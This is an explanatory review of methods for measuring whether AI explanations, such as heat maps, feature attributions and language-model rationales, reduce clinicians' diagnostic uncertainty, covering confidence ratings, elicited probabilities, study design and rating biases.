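# Measuring whether AI explanations reduce clinicians' uncertainty

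## AI explanations and uncertainty in clinical decisions

Medical AI systems estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease, or how an illness will develop, and many show an explanation next to the prediction. An AI explanation is anything shown with a prediction to indicate why the system made it, such as a coloured overlay on a scan or a short written rationale. Researchers often judge explanations by asking clinicians how sure they are before and after seeing one. If the clinicians become surer, the researchers may report that the explanation reduced uncertainty. There is no standard instrument for this measurement, and researchers differ in what they ask and how they score the answers.

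Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, ran a small study of this type with five medical experts. The experts looked at microscope images of blood cells, each shown with a model's prediction of the cell type and a score for how uncertain that prediction was, and said how far they agreed with the prediction. They then saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the image behind the model's uncertainty, and said whether their confidence in the prediction had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The model was wrong on three of the nine images despite a low uncertainty score. In four instances, an expert reported more confidence in one of these wrong predictions after seeing the explanation, each time because the explanation matched what the expert had found uncertain.

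In one of those four answers, the expert felt surer, but the prediction was wrong, so her added confidence was misplaced. A match between the highlighted regions and her own doubts is also a strange reason to trust the prediction more. Her answer doesn't show that the highlighted regions affected the model's output. It also doesn't show how sure she was of her own diagnosis, because the question was about her confidence in the model.

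### Kinds of explanation

In radiology the most common explanation is the heat map, which colours the regions of an image that mattered most to the prediction. A radiologist might see a warm-coloured patch over a suspected nodule on a chest CT. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, describes how one popular method, Grad-CAM, produces the map. Grad-CAM starts from the predicted class and works backwards to the network's last convolutional layer, measuring how strongly each region there influences the output. The software then lays the resulting coarse map over the original scan.

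Feature attribution gives each input a number instead of a colour. The best-known method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, used attributions of this type with a model that estimates whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Each source of data (MRI, spinal fluid, genotype and so on) receives a contribution φ, and the contributions add up to the gap between this patient's prediction and a reference prediction:

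p − p_ref = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_K

If the reference is 30% and the patient's prediction is 55%, the 25-point difference might split into 15 points for spinal fluid, 12 for memory tests and −2 for MRI.

Other systems use examples to explain their predictions. A prototype model compares part of a new mammogram with stored images and displays the closest one, perhaps a lesion that turned out to be malignant. Many radiologists already compare cases in this way. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 radiologists and trainees for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*. Fifteen said they use similar cases in most of their decisions, and another 18 said such cases sometimes help. A related method alters the image until the prediction changes. It might show the clinician a smaller, smoother lesion that the model would have classed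 as low risk.

The newest kind of explanation is a written rationale from a language model. In Kamalov's study, language models turned the table of attributions into a paragraph that a clinician could read in seconds. Some systems produce the diagnosis and the rationale together, but the rationale may still be a plausible account composed after the diagnosis was reached.

When Ketabi and colleagues asked radiologists why they wanted explanations, trust was the most common answer, but many also wanted help expressing a degree of certainty in their reports. Standard explanations are poorly suited to that. As Fan (2025) points out in *Position Paper*, they show which factors drove a prediction but not how reliable the prediction is.

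### Clinician uncertainty and model uncertainty

Clinician uncertainty is how unsure a clinician is about a diagnosis or decision, as shown by the probabilities or confidence she states. Two doctors can be unsure to different degrees about the same patient. Bhise, Rajan and colleagues (2017), in *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, reviewed 123 articles on diagnostic uncertainty and found that none defined it. They proposed defining it as a subjective perception of being unable to explain the patient's problem accurately, and noted that new information can raise it as well as lower it.

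Model uncertainty is an estimate of how likely the AI's prediction is to be wrong. It differs from the probability on the screen, such as "82% likelihood of malignancy", which is the model's score for an answer and can be high even when that answer is wrong. Engineers may estimate uncertainty by training several models separately and measuring how much their predictions differ. Wang and colleagues instead used a second network to reconstruct the patient's data from the model's internal summary. A poor reconstruction suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. These estimates can also fail. For example, Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement among separately trained models can shrink to zero while real uncertainty remains.

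Showing clinicians a model's uncertainty does not necessarily make them uncertain too. In the blood-cell study, the experts saw the model's uncertainty score and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers.

More information could remove only part of each kind of uncertainty. The part that comes from lack of knowledge is usually called epistemic, and the part that comes from chance is called aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might be at fifty-fifty on both, but a dictionary could settle only the second. *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties* (Frost, 2026) gives clinical examples: whether a pathologist's diagnosis is correct is an epistemic question, and whether a particular heavy smoker will develop lung cancer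 is an aleatoric one.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty moves as knowledge grows. Frost gives the example of a severe reaction to the gout drug allopurinol. Doctors once thought the reaction was random, but now link it to a gene variant that raises the risk nearly a hundredfold. The boundary also depends on what information is available. Young constructed a case in which more training data never reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation from a different source removes it entirely.

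In an example from Wang and colleagues, their model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man who drank and smoked but was otherwise healthy. The method traced the largest share of the model's uncertainty to the field "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said that the field was not enough and that one had to know how much the man smoked. A clinician could get that detail by asking the patient, but not by collecting thousands more records with the same yes-or-no field.

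Chance also limits how confident an explanation should make a clinician. *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia* records a memory-clinic doctor telling a patient that people with mild cognitive impairment have about a 50% risk of dementia over the next three to four years. If that is the best estimate the evidence allows for this patient, a clinician whose estimate rises from 50% to 90% after reading a fluent explanation has become less uncertain without justification.

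### Faithfulness, plausibility, persuasiveness and usefulness

People call an explanation "good" for at least four different reasons, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Property | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How accurately the explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction | How the output changes when researchers alter the inputs or the model |
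| Plausibility | How well the explanation fits what an expert already finds reasonable | The expert's opinion of the explanation |
| Persuasiveness | How far the explanation moves people towards the AI's answer, right or wrong | Agreement with the AI, with and without the explanation |
| Usefulness | How far the explanation improves the decisions people make | Quality of decisions, with and without the explanation |

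Plausibility is people's opinion of an explanation, while persuasiveness is its effect on what they do. Some researchers use "persuasiveness" as another word for plausibility, but it helps to keep the two separate.

An explanation can have any one of these four properties without the others. Some models for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays learned to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A heat map that highlights the drain is faithful to such a model, but a radiologist will find it absurd. If she has already diagnosed the collapse, the heat map won't sway or help her.

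An explanation map could look plausible because it covers exactly the lesion a clinician had already marked, yet reflect little of what the model computed. Written rationales carry the same risk. When Kamalov withheld costly tests from a dementia model and gave the language models no special instructions, the freely downloadable ones acknowledged the missing tests in only 48% of cases, and some narratives cited a missing test as evidence. People can also welcome explanations without being swayed by them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users valued the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but accepted no more of the AI's advice and were no more confident in their decisions.

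*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a review of experiments on AI advice, reports that the mere presence of an explanation can raise trust, whatever its quality. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses that came with explanations. That figure alone does not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the diagnosis, but it does show that explanations do not reliably protect physicians from trusting a wrong diagnosis.

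*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the clearest example, a hypothetical one, of an explanation that is useful without being faithful or plausible. A text classifier highlights words as its explanation. When it is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when it is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon distrust the odd-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights never reflect what the model used. The punctuation highlights are also implausible, and they help users by making them less likely to rely on the AI when it is wrong.

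Greater confidence alone does not show that an AI explanation is useful. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians were significantly more confident with an AI system that included explanations than without the system, but not significantly more accurate.

### Why human judgement cannot establish faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote their paper because researchers kept treating plausible explanations as if they were faithful to the model's reasoning. They consider a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation shows the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. A doctor who relies on a convincing heat map may make the same mistake as the judge.

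They propose keeping human opinion out of tests of faithfulness. People need explanations because they do not know how the model reached its output, so they have nothing to check an explanation against. An expert who approves of an explanation is comparing it with her own reasoning, which measures plausibility. Using answers that humans have marked as correct introduces the same bias, because a faithful explanation of a mistake should look wrong. Better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful either, as the punctuation example demonstrates.

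People sometimes know part of what a model uses, for instance when an engineer has deliberately trained it on a shortcut, but they know this from the experiment and not from how the explanation looks. Kamalov likewise relied on an experiment. To test a narrative's claim that a missing brain scan would change the prediction, he restored the real scan and checked whether the prediction changed. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a paper on grading explanations, also cites a warning from Jacovi and Goldberg's later work that treating plausibility as the mark of a good explanation might encourage deception.

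### How an explanation could inform a clinician

It is not obvious that an explanation should reduce a clinician's uncertainty at all. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal decision-maker who has all the patient's data and knows exactly how such data relate to the disease. The software computes the explanation from those same data and the prediction, so it contains nothing new for this reader. With R for the best expected result from a given set of information, they prove that

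R(data, prediction, explanation) = R(data, prediction).

Any benefit must therefore come from the ways in which real clinicians fall short of the ideal, and there are two main routes.

An explanation can give the clinician facts about the patient that she had missed. A heat map may draw her attention to a small nodule, or an attribution list to a laboratory value she had skipped. Whether this helps depends on the decision. In Guo and colleagues' example, a physician must choose whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and doing nothing scores a fixed value between the two. If that value is 0.5, she should order the biopsy whenever she puts the probability of disease above 50%. An explanation that raises her estimate from 60% to 90% makes her much more certain but does not change her decision, while one that lowers it from 60% to 40% reverses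 the decision without changing how certain she is.

An explanation can also help the clinician judge whether to trust a particular prediction. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) separate three things a person might learn: the right answer, what the model will predict, and when the model errs. Explanations are derived from the model, so by themselves they can show only what the model does. People must add their own knowledge to work out the right answer or recognize the model's errors. For example, a clinician can use a heat map on a prostate scan to spot an error only if she knows where the prostate is.

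Researchers disagree about how much explanations can help. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer, as a highlighted path proves that a maze has a way out. Few medical explanations come close to allowing this. Guo and colleagues reply that a signal that reveals little about the disease can still help if the clinician can tell from it that the model is unreliable and use her own information instead. Their view seems to fit medicine better, since doctors can usually draw on an examination and the patient's history. Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions have given mixed results.

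Judging the reliability of an AI prediction can properly leave a clinician less sure. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a collapsed lung at 60%, and the AI's positive result raises her estimate to 85%. The heat map then shows that the model had picked out a chest drain, so she discounts the prediction and goes back to 60%. The explanation has rightly made her less certain. Wang and colleagues counted this kind of change as a success. When the model was wrong and its uncertainty score was high, their explanations lowered the experts' confidence in its predictions.

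## Asking clinicians to rate explanations and their own confidence

The easiest way to find out whether an explanation made clinicians more confident is to ask them to rate, on a scale, how sure they are of their own judgement. In a before-and-after design, a clinician diagnoses the case and rates her confidence, then sees the explanation and rates her confidence again. If her rating goes from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale, her confidence has risen by 2 points.

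If a clinician first rates her confidence before seeing the AI's prediction and rates it again after seeing the explanation, any change reflects the prediction and the explanation together. A third rating, taken after the prediction but before the explanation, separates their effects. She might give 4 on her own, 6 after the prediction and 6 again after the explanation, which would mean the explanation did not raise her confidence.

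A retrospective change question is quicker than asking for confidence ratings before and after the explanation. Researchers ask the clinician once, at the end, whether the explanation raised her confidence, lowered it or left it the same. Her answer depends on her memory of how sure she was before.

Researchers can also ask clinicians to rate the explanation itself, for instance as clear or useful, instead of their own confidence. High ratings don't necessarily mean less uncertainty. In *CHORAL* (2026), which describes an AI system that predicts how patients' conditions will develop, clinicians rated seven-point items on usefulness and fit with their work. One item asked whether the information helped them notice things that were hard to determine from the data and needed checking. A clinician who gives that item a 7 may well be less certain than she was before seeing the information.

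### What 82 healthcare studies asked

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, collected 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI model. Most participants had medical training. Researchers measured confidence in 22 of the studies, and the review lists what they asked. Some of the questions have little in common beyond the word "confidence" (XAI is short for explainable AI):

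| Sample item | What the clinician is rating |
|---|---|
| "How confident you are with your diagnosis" | Her own diagnosis |
| "Did the AI assistance increase your level of confidence when grading splenic injuries?" | The remembered effect of the whole AI system |
| "XAI increases clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses" | A general claim about explanations |
| "I feel very confident about using the system" | Her feelings about using the software |

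Confidence ratings don't always measure clinicians' uncertainty directly. In one study, researchers asked clinicians whether they felt more confident when the system's prediction supported their initial belief, which is closer to a question about reassurance. In other work, clinicians rated their confidence in the AI's classification, which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues classified as a measure of the model's perceived competence. Readers therefore need to check what clinicians were asked to interpret a finding that "confidence rose."

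Only one entry in the list explicitly describes calculating the difference between participants' confidence before and after the AI's advice. Participants estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack from 0 to 100% and used a slider to show how confident they were in that estimate. The estimate is an elicited probability, and it can stay the same while confidence in it changes.

Questions about the explanation itself vary as much. One item was "The explanation of the prediction is clear and reasonable", which combines two questions, since an explanation can be clear but medically unreasonable. Many researchers also asked people whether they understood the AI, although people tend to overestimate their own understanding. Of the 33 studies that covered understanding, 17 relied on self-report alone, and only two used questionnaires to test participants' understanding of how the model worked.

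Most research teams wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. A one-point rise in one study therefore can't be compared with a one-point rise in another.

### The CLIX-M checklist

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, drew on a qualitative study and recent literature to produce a 14-item checklist for people who develop or evaluate explanations. The first item is the purpose of the explanation. The next three cover its clinical qualities, five cover technical matters such as consistency, and the last five cover the model and the interpretation of the results, including bias and limitations.

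Clinicians rate the three clinical qualities on four-point scales:

| Quality | Lowest | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain relevance | Very irrelevant | Irrelevant | Relevant | Very relevant |
| Coherence | Very incoherent | Incoherent | Coherent | Very coherent |
| Actionability | Not actionable | Slightly actionable | Actionable | Highly actionable |

An explanation is relevant if it bears on the clinical task, coherent if it fits medical knowledge and the clinician's reasoning, and actionable if the clinician can act on it. Brankovic and colleagues treat all three as aspects of plausibility.

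Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding the ratings up, because each one captures something different and a total gives only a rough impression of usability. They give the example of an explanation that points to length of stay. It could be very relevant and coherent, because patients who have been in hospital for a long time are more likely to deteriorate, but the clinician can't change how long the patient has already been there. Scored from 1 to 4 for relevance, coherence and actionability, this explanation might get 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. An explanation that gets 3 on every scale also totals 9, and it may be more helpful. The same score can also mean different things on different scales, since two of the four answers on relevance are negative but only one of the four on actionability is. They recommend counting how many experts chose each answer instead.

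The checklist's "confidence" item concerns how certain the explanation is, not how certain the clinician is. To estimate this, developers recompute the explanation many times, using different samples of the data or models trained from different random starting points. The explanation is stable if, for example, blood pressure is the top factor in nearly every run. If blood pressure ranks first in one run and ninth in the next, a clinician should give its rank little weight. No clinician takes part in this test, and none of the other 13 items covers how sure clinicians are about the patient.

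Researchers have begun to use CLIX-M as a reporting form. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which describes a system for rare diseases, matches its results to all 14 items. Its evidence for coherence includes how closely senior clinicians' scores agreed on 11 cases. This agreement is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the explanations were coherent, because clinicians can also agree that an explanation makes no sense.

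### Five experts and nine blood cells

The blood-cell study by Wang and colleagues shows the uses and limits of a retrospective change question. The nine images were divided equally into three groups. The model was right with a low uncertainty score in the first group, wrong with a high score in the second, and wrong with a low score in the third. For each image, the five experts answered "increased", "decreased" or "no change" and gave a reason, for a total of 45 answers, 15 per group.

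The experts' confidence tended to rise when the model was right and to fall when it was wrong and its uncertainty score was high. When the model was wrong and the score was low, the answers were mixed, and in four of the 15 the expert had become more confident. Wang and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with the reliability of the prediction.

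The study's design makes that conclusion hard to rely on. In the first two groups, the uncertainty score already indicated correctly whether to trust the model, so experts could have produced the same pattern by following the score alone. The explanations were most needed in the third group, where the score was misleading, but they did not reliably help there. The study also had no images on which the model was right but uncertain. An explanation that lowered confidence whenever the uncertainty score was high would therefore look successful in this study, but in practice it would also discourage clinicians from accepting correct predictions.

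Five raters are enough to show that something can happen. One expert who becomes surer of a wrong prediction, and explains why, proves that the risk is real. Five are too few to show how common it is. The 15 answers in each group came from the same five people, so they can't count as 15 independent opinions. If an explanation had no effect and each expert was equally likely to lean up or down, all five would lean up with probability

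(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

If five clinicians were each equally likely to rate an explanation favorably or unfavorably, at least four would rate it favorably with probability 6/32, or about 19%. Anything short of unanimity could therefore easily be luck. A panel this small can also easily miss rare problems. If one clinician in ten reacted badly to an explanation, 59% of five-person panels would not include anyone who did.

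Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies and classed any with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, however good its design. They admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Small panels are common. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies in their review had 16 participants or fewer. They think researchers with so few participants would learn more from thorough interviews.

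### Ten radiologists and their willingness to adopt AI

Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, asked ten radiologists to stage lung cancer, which means judging the extent of the tumour and how far it has spread. Each radiologist read three cases. They first staged each case without AI, then could revise the stage after seeing an AI recommendation and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a heat map in one case, a plot of concepts the AI had supposedly learned in another, and a decision tree in the third.

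The researchers didn't use AI to produce the recommendations and explanations. They built them from a radiologist's real reports, and altered one recommendation for each participant to provoke a disagreement. Not using AI kept technical faults in the explanations from affecting the comparison, but it also means we can't use the ratings to assess faithfulness.

After each case, the radiologists rated how likely they were to adopt the system, compared with one that gave no explanation. A 3 on the five-point scale meant no difference.

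| Explanation | More likely to adopt | No difference | Less likely to adopt | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Concept plot | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Decision tree | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

By the same reasoning as above, the probability of getting ten out of ten by chance is 1 in 1,024. The explanations made the system more attractive, but only one radiologist changed a patient's stage after seeing one. Changes in confidence varied and occurred mostly where the radiologist and the AI had disagreed.

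The result for usefulness is weaker than it looks. The radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 5, and Baskerville and colleagues tested whether the ratings were above 1, the lowest possible answer, so even a 2 counted in favour of the explanation. Heat maps passed this test with p = 0.001, but their median rating was 3.5, only half a point above the middle of the scale.

### What distorts ratings

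People who take part in a study often want to help the researcher, so cues about what the researcher hopes to find can influence their answers. Psychologists call these cues demand characteristics. *CHiRPE* (2026) reproduces the instructions for clinicians who rated seven ways of explaining a text-analysis tool's predictions. The clinicians read that the tool sometimes struggled to explain itself, "that's where we need your help", and that they could be involved in the paper as clinical advisors. This wording probably made them less willing to give low ratings. The pressure to rate explanations favorably may have been stronger in the lung cancer study, where the initials of the ten participants match those of ten of the paper's authors.

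It is unclear how much such cues matter. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites research with more than 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the results. But a co-author also has a stake in the outcome. Participants bring their own expectations too. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) reports an experiment with 64 people in which a placebo effect persisted even when the researchers described the AI negatively. Clinicians who expect AI to help may report that an explanation helped them, regardless of what it contained.

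A clinician's general impression of a system can also influence every item on the form, which psychologists call a halo effect. A radiologist who likes the look of a system may rate it as clear, relevant and trustworthy without considering each quality separately, so seven high marks may reflect a single opinion. A bad impression can lower ratings in the same way. In the lung cancer study, some explanations revealed flaws in the AI's reasoning, such as an oversimplified rule based on distance from the main tumour. Participants often blamed the explanation for these errors, especially with the concept plots. An explanation could therefore get a poor rating because it revealed a flaw, even though explanations are meant to do that.

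Clinicians also use the same scale differently. Two who are equally unsure may rate their confidence as 3 and 4 out of 5. Subtracting each clinician's first rating from her second removes this difference if it is consistent, but a clinician who starts at 5 can't report an increase. A step from 2 to 3 also may not mean as much as a step from 4 to 5. A retrospective question, which asks clinicians afterward whether their confidence changed, lets someone who was already sure answer "increased", but it doesn't measure the size of the change.

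This method's main weakness is that it relies on memory, and the best evidence for this comes from research on patients' recovery. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* describes an imaginary conversation between a doctor and a man who had a prostate operation six months earlier. The man rates his health now as 5 out of 10. He remembers it as 9 before the operation, then thinks he told the doctor 6, but the doctor's notes record a 3. His health has therefore improved by 2 points according to the notes, but fallen by 4 according to his memory.

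Real patients make similar errors. In *Breast cancer survivors` recollection of their quality of life*, survivors with a poorer quality of life at follow-up underestimated their earlier quality of life more on nine of the ten scales. Present feelings also affect patients' answers when they are asked directly how much they have changed. In *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings*, these answers were more closely related to patients' current state than to their earlier one. For sleep problems, the scores from before and after together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the answers. *Clinical cut-offs for hip- and knee arthroplasty outcome* suggests that asking about the current state at both times may work better. *Responsiveness of PROMIS and Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) Depression Scales* describes a measure that does this by subtracting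 one rating of current mood from another.

A clinician in an experiment has to think back a few minutes rather than six months, so she should forget less, but once she feels certain she may still misjudge how unsure she was. Collecting ratings before and after the explanation avoids this problem, but the explanation can change how she uses the scale. Suppose a radiologist rates her confidence at 6 out of 7, and a heat map then draws her attention to a nodule she had missed. She revises her diagnosis and gives another 6, so the ratings show no change even though she now thinks her first one was far too high.

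### The case for ratings

Clinicians can answer a single confidence question in seconds after each case, whereas Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues warn that a 20-question survey is too long for people who can spare five minutes. The question also measures how certain the clinician feels, which other methods miss. If diagnostic uncertainty is a subjective perception, as Bhise and colleagues proposed, then this self-report is the most direct evidence of it.

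How confident clinicians feel also affects whether they use a tool. Baskerville and colleagues name trust and confidence in the system as key drivers of the radiologists' willingness to adopt it. An accurate system can't help patients if doctors won't use it. In the same study, most radiologists ranked the concept plots last because they were hard to interpret, and participants asked for explanations whose depth they could adjust to the difficulty of the case. Ratings can reveal such problems early, so developers can act on them long before a large trial.

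A rating is more informative when the clinician gives a reason for it. In the blood-cell study, the experts' reasons showed that four misplaced increases in confidence came from the same mistake. Without those reasons, the increases would have looked like random noise. Good ratings are still no substitute for better decisions. Din and colleagues compared types of explanation and found that heat maps and other attribution methods were more often linked to better opinions among clinicians, but their effect on decisions remained unclear.

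## Eliciting probabilities before and after an explanation

Researchers can ask a clinician to estimate the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a patient has pneumonia, instead of asking how sure she is. Her answer, called an elicited probability, shows both her opinion and how certain she is of it. If she answers 10%, she thinks the patient does not have pneumonia and is 90% sure that she is right.

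Researchers can check stated probabilities against outcomes. If a radiologist gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of having a disease, about 70 of them should turn out to have it. If only 40 do, her estimates are too high. Statisticians use the term "calibration" for the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Researchers can't check a confidence rating of 6 out of 7 this way, because nobody has defined how often a 6 should be right.

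Researchers can also compare a probability with a treatment threshold, such as the 50% in the earlier biopsy example. A clinician should act when the odds of disease exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed diagnosis:

p / (1 − p) > cost of false alarm / cost of missed diagnosis

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked radiologists for both a probability and a follow-up recommendation, and used the answers to infer how the radiologists weighed false alarms against missed findings. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, which implies a probability threshold of about one in three for recommending follow-up. Thresholds varied widely, from about 21% to 56% among the middle half of radiologists.

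### Response formats

The simplest format is a slider. Agarwal and colleagues used a continuous one, divided into six labelled bands from "highly unlikely" (below 10%) to "highly likely" (90% and above). *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) used sliders that started at 0% and moved in steps of 10 points. Its 19 participants, all veterinary radiologists, had to consider 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs, or 1,320 sliders per person. A slider still at 0% could mean that the radiologist was certain the finding was absent, or that they never touched the slider.

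Coarse steps also prevent clinicians from recording small probabilities accurately. A 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors has about a 0.2–0.3% chance of breast cancer before a mammogram, but the nearest steps on that slider are 0 and 10%.

Clinicians seem to round their answers even without a slider. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) asked 553 primary care practitioners for probabilities in four clinical scenarios, and all 12 median answers were multiples of 5. Rounding 52% to 50% does little harm, but rounding 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five. Answers of 0% or 100% make the odds zero or infinite. Morgan and colleagues changed these answers to 0.1% and 99.9%, while Agarwal and colleagues limited all answers to between 5% and 95% when they calculated odds. If a clinician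 goes from 99% to 100%, her odds rise tenfold under the first rule and don't change under the second.

An answer of 50% can mean even odds or "I don't know". Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys that asked people about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found a suspicious cluster of answers at 50%. The cluster disappeared when they gave people an explicit response scale. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, attribute such clusters to people using the phrase "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that numbers were less prone to this problem than words such as "likely".

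A clinician's uncertainty can seem to fall sharply even if the explanation taught her nothing. Suppose she answers 50% because she has no idea, then answers 10% after seeing the explanation. If she already knew that one in ten such patients has the disease, 10% would have been a sensible answer from the start. A follow-up question can help separate estimates from answers that mean "I don't know". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asked whether each number was a good estimate or whether they did not know.

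Researchers should require a clinician's probabilities for several diagnoses to add up to 100% only if exactly one of the diagnoses can be right. Agarwal and colleagues tested their participants on this with a patient who definitely has either edema or consolidation, with edema twice as likely, so the right answers are about 67% and 33%. But a patient can have both pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, so the probabilities for those may add up to more than 100%. If the form forces a total of 100%, an explanation that makes pneumonia look more likely will lower the reported probability of fluid, even if the explanation has no bearing on fluid. A fixed list of diagnoses can also leave out the one the clinician favours.

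Some decisions concern a quantity, such as a dose. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin doses and explains them. To measure uncertainty about a dose, researchers could ask the clinician for an interval that she is 80% sure contains the best one, say 10 to 16 units, and see whether it narrows after the explanation. About 80% of such intervals should contain the best dose, and if only half do, they are too narrow. Clinicians could easily misread the question and give the range of doses they consider acceptable. The intervals are also hard to check, because nobody observes what the patient's blood sugar would have been on a different dose.

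### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation by asking clinicians for a probability before the AI's prediction, after the prediction, and after the explanation, the same three stages as for a confidence rating. If a clinician gives 40%, 65% and 70%, the explanation accounts for only 5 of the 30 percentage points of change.

The same design can separate the prediction's effect on accuracy from the explanation's. In an experiment that Din and colleagues describe, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose 5.2 points with the prediction, from 82.5% to 87.7%, and another 0.8 points with the heat map, to 88.5%. The second increase was not statistically significant.

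Even the change at the last step combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of another look at the case. A clinician might notice a nodule on the third look that she would have found without a heat map. To separate the two effects, a study can randomly assign half the clinicians to see the explanation at the third step and the other half to see only the prediction again. If the first group's probabilities move by 5 points and the second group's by 4, the explanation contributed about 1 point.

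Researchers also need to control who sees the explanation. In the insulin system, clinicians click a button to open it. Those who click may already be less sure than those who don't, so comparing the two groups would mix the explanation's effect with clinicians' reasons for opening it.

The main alternative is to randomise clinicians to separate groups. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment, each of 101 radiologists saw a language model's output in only one format: a diagnosis on its own, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Participants in this design have no earlier answer to defend, and they are less likely to guess what the researchers are comparing.

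However, separate groups need many more people because clinicians differ so much. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment with groups of 39, 39 and 43 participants. One group saw figures on the AI's performance, another saw which features contributed to its prediction, and the third saw examples. On average, the groups correctly identified 62%, 60% and 62% of the patients who were ill. Individual results had a standard deviation of 21 points, so two groups of this size could easily differ by up to 9 points by chance. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate benefit from the explanations.

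Comparing separate groups also can't show how any one clinician changed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI predictions and then with explanations too. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points with the explanations, but 34 dermatologists did better and 20 did worse. The average alone doesn't show these individual changes, though some are surely due to chance.

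### Anchoring, order effects and wash-out periods

People tend to stay close to a judgement they have already made, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. A clinician who has just entered 40% may be reluctant to move far from it, so asking for the first probability can affect the second.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this by assigning veterinary radiologists to one of two groups. One group saw each X-ray together with the AI's results. The other recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's results and could then revise them, but rarely did, even when the AI disagreed. This second group also agreed less with the AI than the first group did, whether the AI was right or wrong, and found it less useful. The AI outperformed the radiologists, but following it more closely improved the first group's results only marginally, because they also accepted some of its mistakes.

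The experiment was small, and the radiologists saw only predictions with confidence scores, not explanations. But it suggests that a before-and-after study may underestimate how much an explanation would change the probabilities given by clinicians who see the scan and all the AI's output together. For hospitals where the AI's output appears alongside the scan, comparing separate groups of clinicians would give a more realistic estimate.

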